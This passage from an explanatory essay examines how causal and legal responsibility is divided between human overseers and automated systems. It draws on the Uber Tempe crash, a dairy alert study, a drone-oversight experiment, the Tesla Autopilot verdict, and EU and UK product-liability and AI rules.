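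On the last trip, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which is plausible, but the gaze measurements cover only this trip. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed video of her earlier shifts, so we cannot tell whether her attention had declined over the 73 trips or had been poor from the start.

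| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and ignores her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
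| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. When Volvo simulated its own braking function for 20 variations of Herzberg's path, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested a standard XC90 with a dummy, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

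Under the 1/(N + 1) rule described earlier, Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo functions would probably each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The removal of the second operator is harder to judge because nobody knows whether that person would have been watching the road at the right moment.

### A share of 0 for the wrong reason

The ResQu formula gives a very different result. The NTSB describes two occasions on that trip when Vasquez took control, the first three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging and the second 0.18 seconds after the final alert. If we divide the trip into intervals of a few seconds and note for each whether there was an alert and whether she took control, the alerts predict her actions perfectly, so her share is 0. We did this calculation for this reference, and two events are far too few for a reliable estimate.

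The second takeover came too soon after the alert to be a response to it, and Vasquez had already looked up. But even the same pattern in a longer log would not excuse her. The dairy operator's share of causal responsibility was also 0, because obeying the alert was the best available policy. Vasquez's job, however, was to notice what the automation missed, so a share of 0 would mean she was not doing that job.

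### What the board and the prosecutors concluded

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

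The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described Uber's managers as complacent too. He said they removed the observer partly because everything was going well. They had installed cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, which gave it reason to expect such lapses.

Fortune (2019) reported that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show, and that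 Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Because of the plea, no jury weighed these arguments.

Uber later undid most of the changes. It restored the second operator, kept the Volvo functions on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber found in its own simulation that the September 2018 software would have prevented the crash. These measures suggest what Uber could have done differently, but making the system safer later does not prove that Uber was negligent in using the earlier version.

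### How responsibility looks from outside

At the dairy, Douer and colleagues asked five employees to judge an operator in three scenarios. In the first, the operator obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, considered obeying the alert mostly correct and assigned little responsibility. The other four (the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker) held the operator fully or almost fully responsible.

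In the second scenario, the operator again obeys a false alert, but only 400 litres are lost and the container could plausibly have been empty. This time the supervisor and both managers held the operator only partially responsible. In the third, the operator suspects a false alert and goes to check, but the alert is correct and the delay causes a small loss. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible. An operator at this dairy could therefore expect blame whether they obeyed an alert or questioned it.

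There was only one respondent per job, so these answers are anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. But they report the same tendency in their earlier laboratory work, where people attributed more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

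The calculation leaves out one of the managers' arguments, that the operator in the first scenario should have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. It allows only for washing the container or inspecting it. Calling about every alert would hardly be worthwhile, because there are about 144 a day and obeying them all costs only a little over 1 shekel per alert in ruined milk. But when the operator suspects a false alert, obeying it costs 11 shekels on average, so a quick call might be cheaper. The best operator's share would then rise above 0, because the operator's own memory would determine when to call.

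Operators' own sense of responsibility can also be a poor guide to their influence. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six available to one group and disabled the least suitable ones for the other groups, leaving them four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

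Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two, four or six did not differ significantly from one another. If we ignore the option to reject everything, a person choosing among six actions resolves up to 2.6 bits of uncertainty, compared with at most 1 bit for two actions. The AI could therefore take over much of the decision without measurably changing how responsible people felt. Participants gave these ratings just after a crash that none of the six actions would have prevented.

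Disabling actions improved accuracy only when a single action was left, which is also when people felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add a pseudo-choice, such as between a suitable action and an obviously bad one. This could preserve operators' feeling of responsibility without giving them any real influence. The participants were not experts and nothing was at stake, so professional overseers might be better at noticing that they have no real choice.

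### How a jury divided the fault

A criminal court convicts or acquits each defendant, but a civil jury may have to divide fault into percentages. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

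Tesla blamed McGee, but the court let the most important defect claims go to trial because, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, a driver's misconduct does not rule out a defective design. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

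The 67 percent also reflects whether McGee and Tesla each did what the law required, so it is not an operator's share in the ResQu sense. A court could not replace one figure with the other even with perfect records of McGee's driving.

The same percentages can also lead to different payments. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that an injured driver who sued Tesla and was assigned the same share of fault would have received nothing in most US states. Many states bar claims by people who bear more than half of the fault. A bystander can recover Tesla's third of the damages, although the driver's and the car's contributions to the crash are the same in both cases.

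Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive award had no legal basis and stressed that the jury had found McGee primarily responsible. The second point is weak by itself, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and a company with a minor share of the fault can still have been reckless. The real dispute is whether Tesla was reckless. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, also objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, but its supporters can reintroduce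 it.

### When the maker can still change the product

Carmakers can now change cars they have already sold by sending them new software. Older product liability law is poorly suited to this because it mostly judges a product as it was when it left the maker. Under the European Union's 1985 directive, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at that point.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product and extends the maker's liability for as long as the product remains under the maker's control, which includes being able to supply updates.

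| What changes after the sale | Effect under the new directive |
|---|---|
| The maker's update introduces a defect | The maker is liable, even if the product was safe when sold |
| The maker fails to supply an update that safety requires | The maker is liable if supplying it was within the maker's control |
| The owner does not install a safety update | The maker is not liable for the missing update |
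| The product learns dangerous behaviour in use | The court considers its ability to learn when deciding whether it is defective |
| Someone else substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control and puts it back into use | That person or company counts as the manufacturer |

The directive's introductory text also states that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This directly answers Matthias's argument about learning machines, because the maker chose to sell a machine that learns, even if they cannot predict what it will learn.

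If the cracked item from the earlier example injured a customer in the EU, the factory would be liable as the maker of a defective item. The customer would not have to prove that the inspector, the manager or the device's developer was at fault, and the factory could not reduce the compensation by pointing to the developer's update. The directive would not make the inspector liable, because the inspector is not a manufacturer. How responsibility was divided would matter only if the factory later tried to recover money from the developer.

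The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some medical and recruitment tools, need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes through continued learning are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance.

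This test concerns the system, so it can miss changes in the operator's role. A threshold change like the one in Douer and Meyer's second experiment could leave far more of each decision to the operator, but it would not trigger a new assessment if the provider of a high-risk system had planned it.

The Act's rules on human oversight partly fill this gap. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to overreliance, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

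Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers how a self-driving car hands control back to a person. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. To end this immunity, the car must issue a transition demand that the person can perceive and that leaves enough time to prepare to take over. The car must also be able to respond safely if the person does not take over. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

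An alert 0.2 seconds before impact would fail this standard. But the immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because the Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. Operators of test vehicles like Uber's therefore keep a driver's duties.

British law also deals with missed updates. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. But the insurer can limit what it pays policyholders for their own injuries if they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety.

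### Should the operator answer for it?

One advantage of holding the operator answerable is that her duty is clear. Vasquez knew about the phone ban, and she would probably have had time to prevent the crash if she had been watching. If operators could avoid responsibility by pointing to their employer's other mistakes, they would have less reason to stay alert. County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle" on a trip that ended in a death. That description of her role is true whatever Uber did.

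Critics reply that such a duty can leave the operator blamed for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a collision. Uber, not Vasquez, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed her colleague and left the camera footage unwatched. The NTSB also cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber had given her a task that people often fail at.

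In the Tempe case, this objection is more convincing as a criticism of how prosecutors treated Uber than as a defence of Vasquez. Her duty did not conflict with Uber's, and the Benavides jury showed that a court can hold both a driver and a company responsible for the same crash. The objection is much stronger for the dairy operator, whose colleagues blame the operator both for obeying an alert and for checking it. They are not enforcing a clear duty, because neither action would satisfy them.
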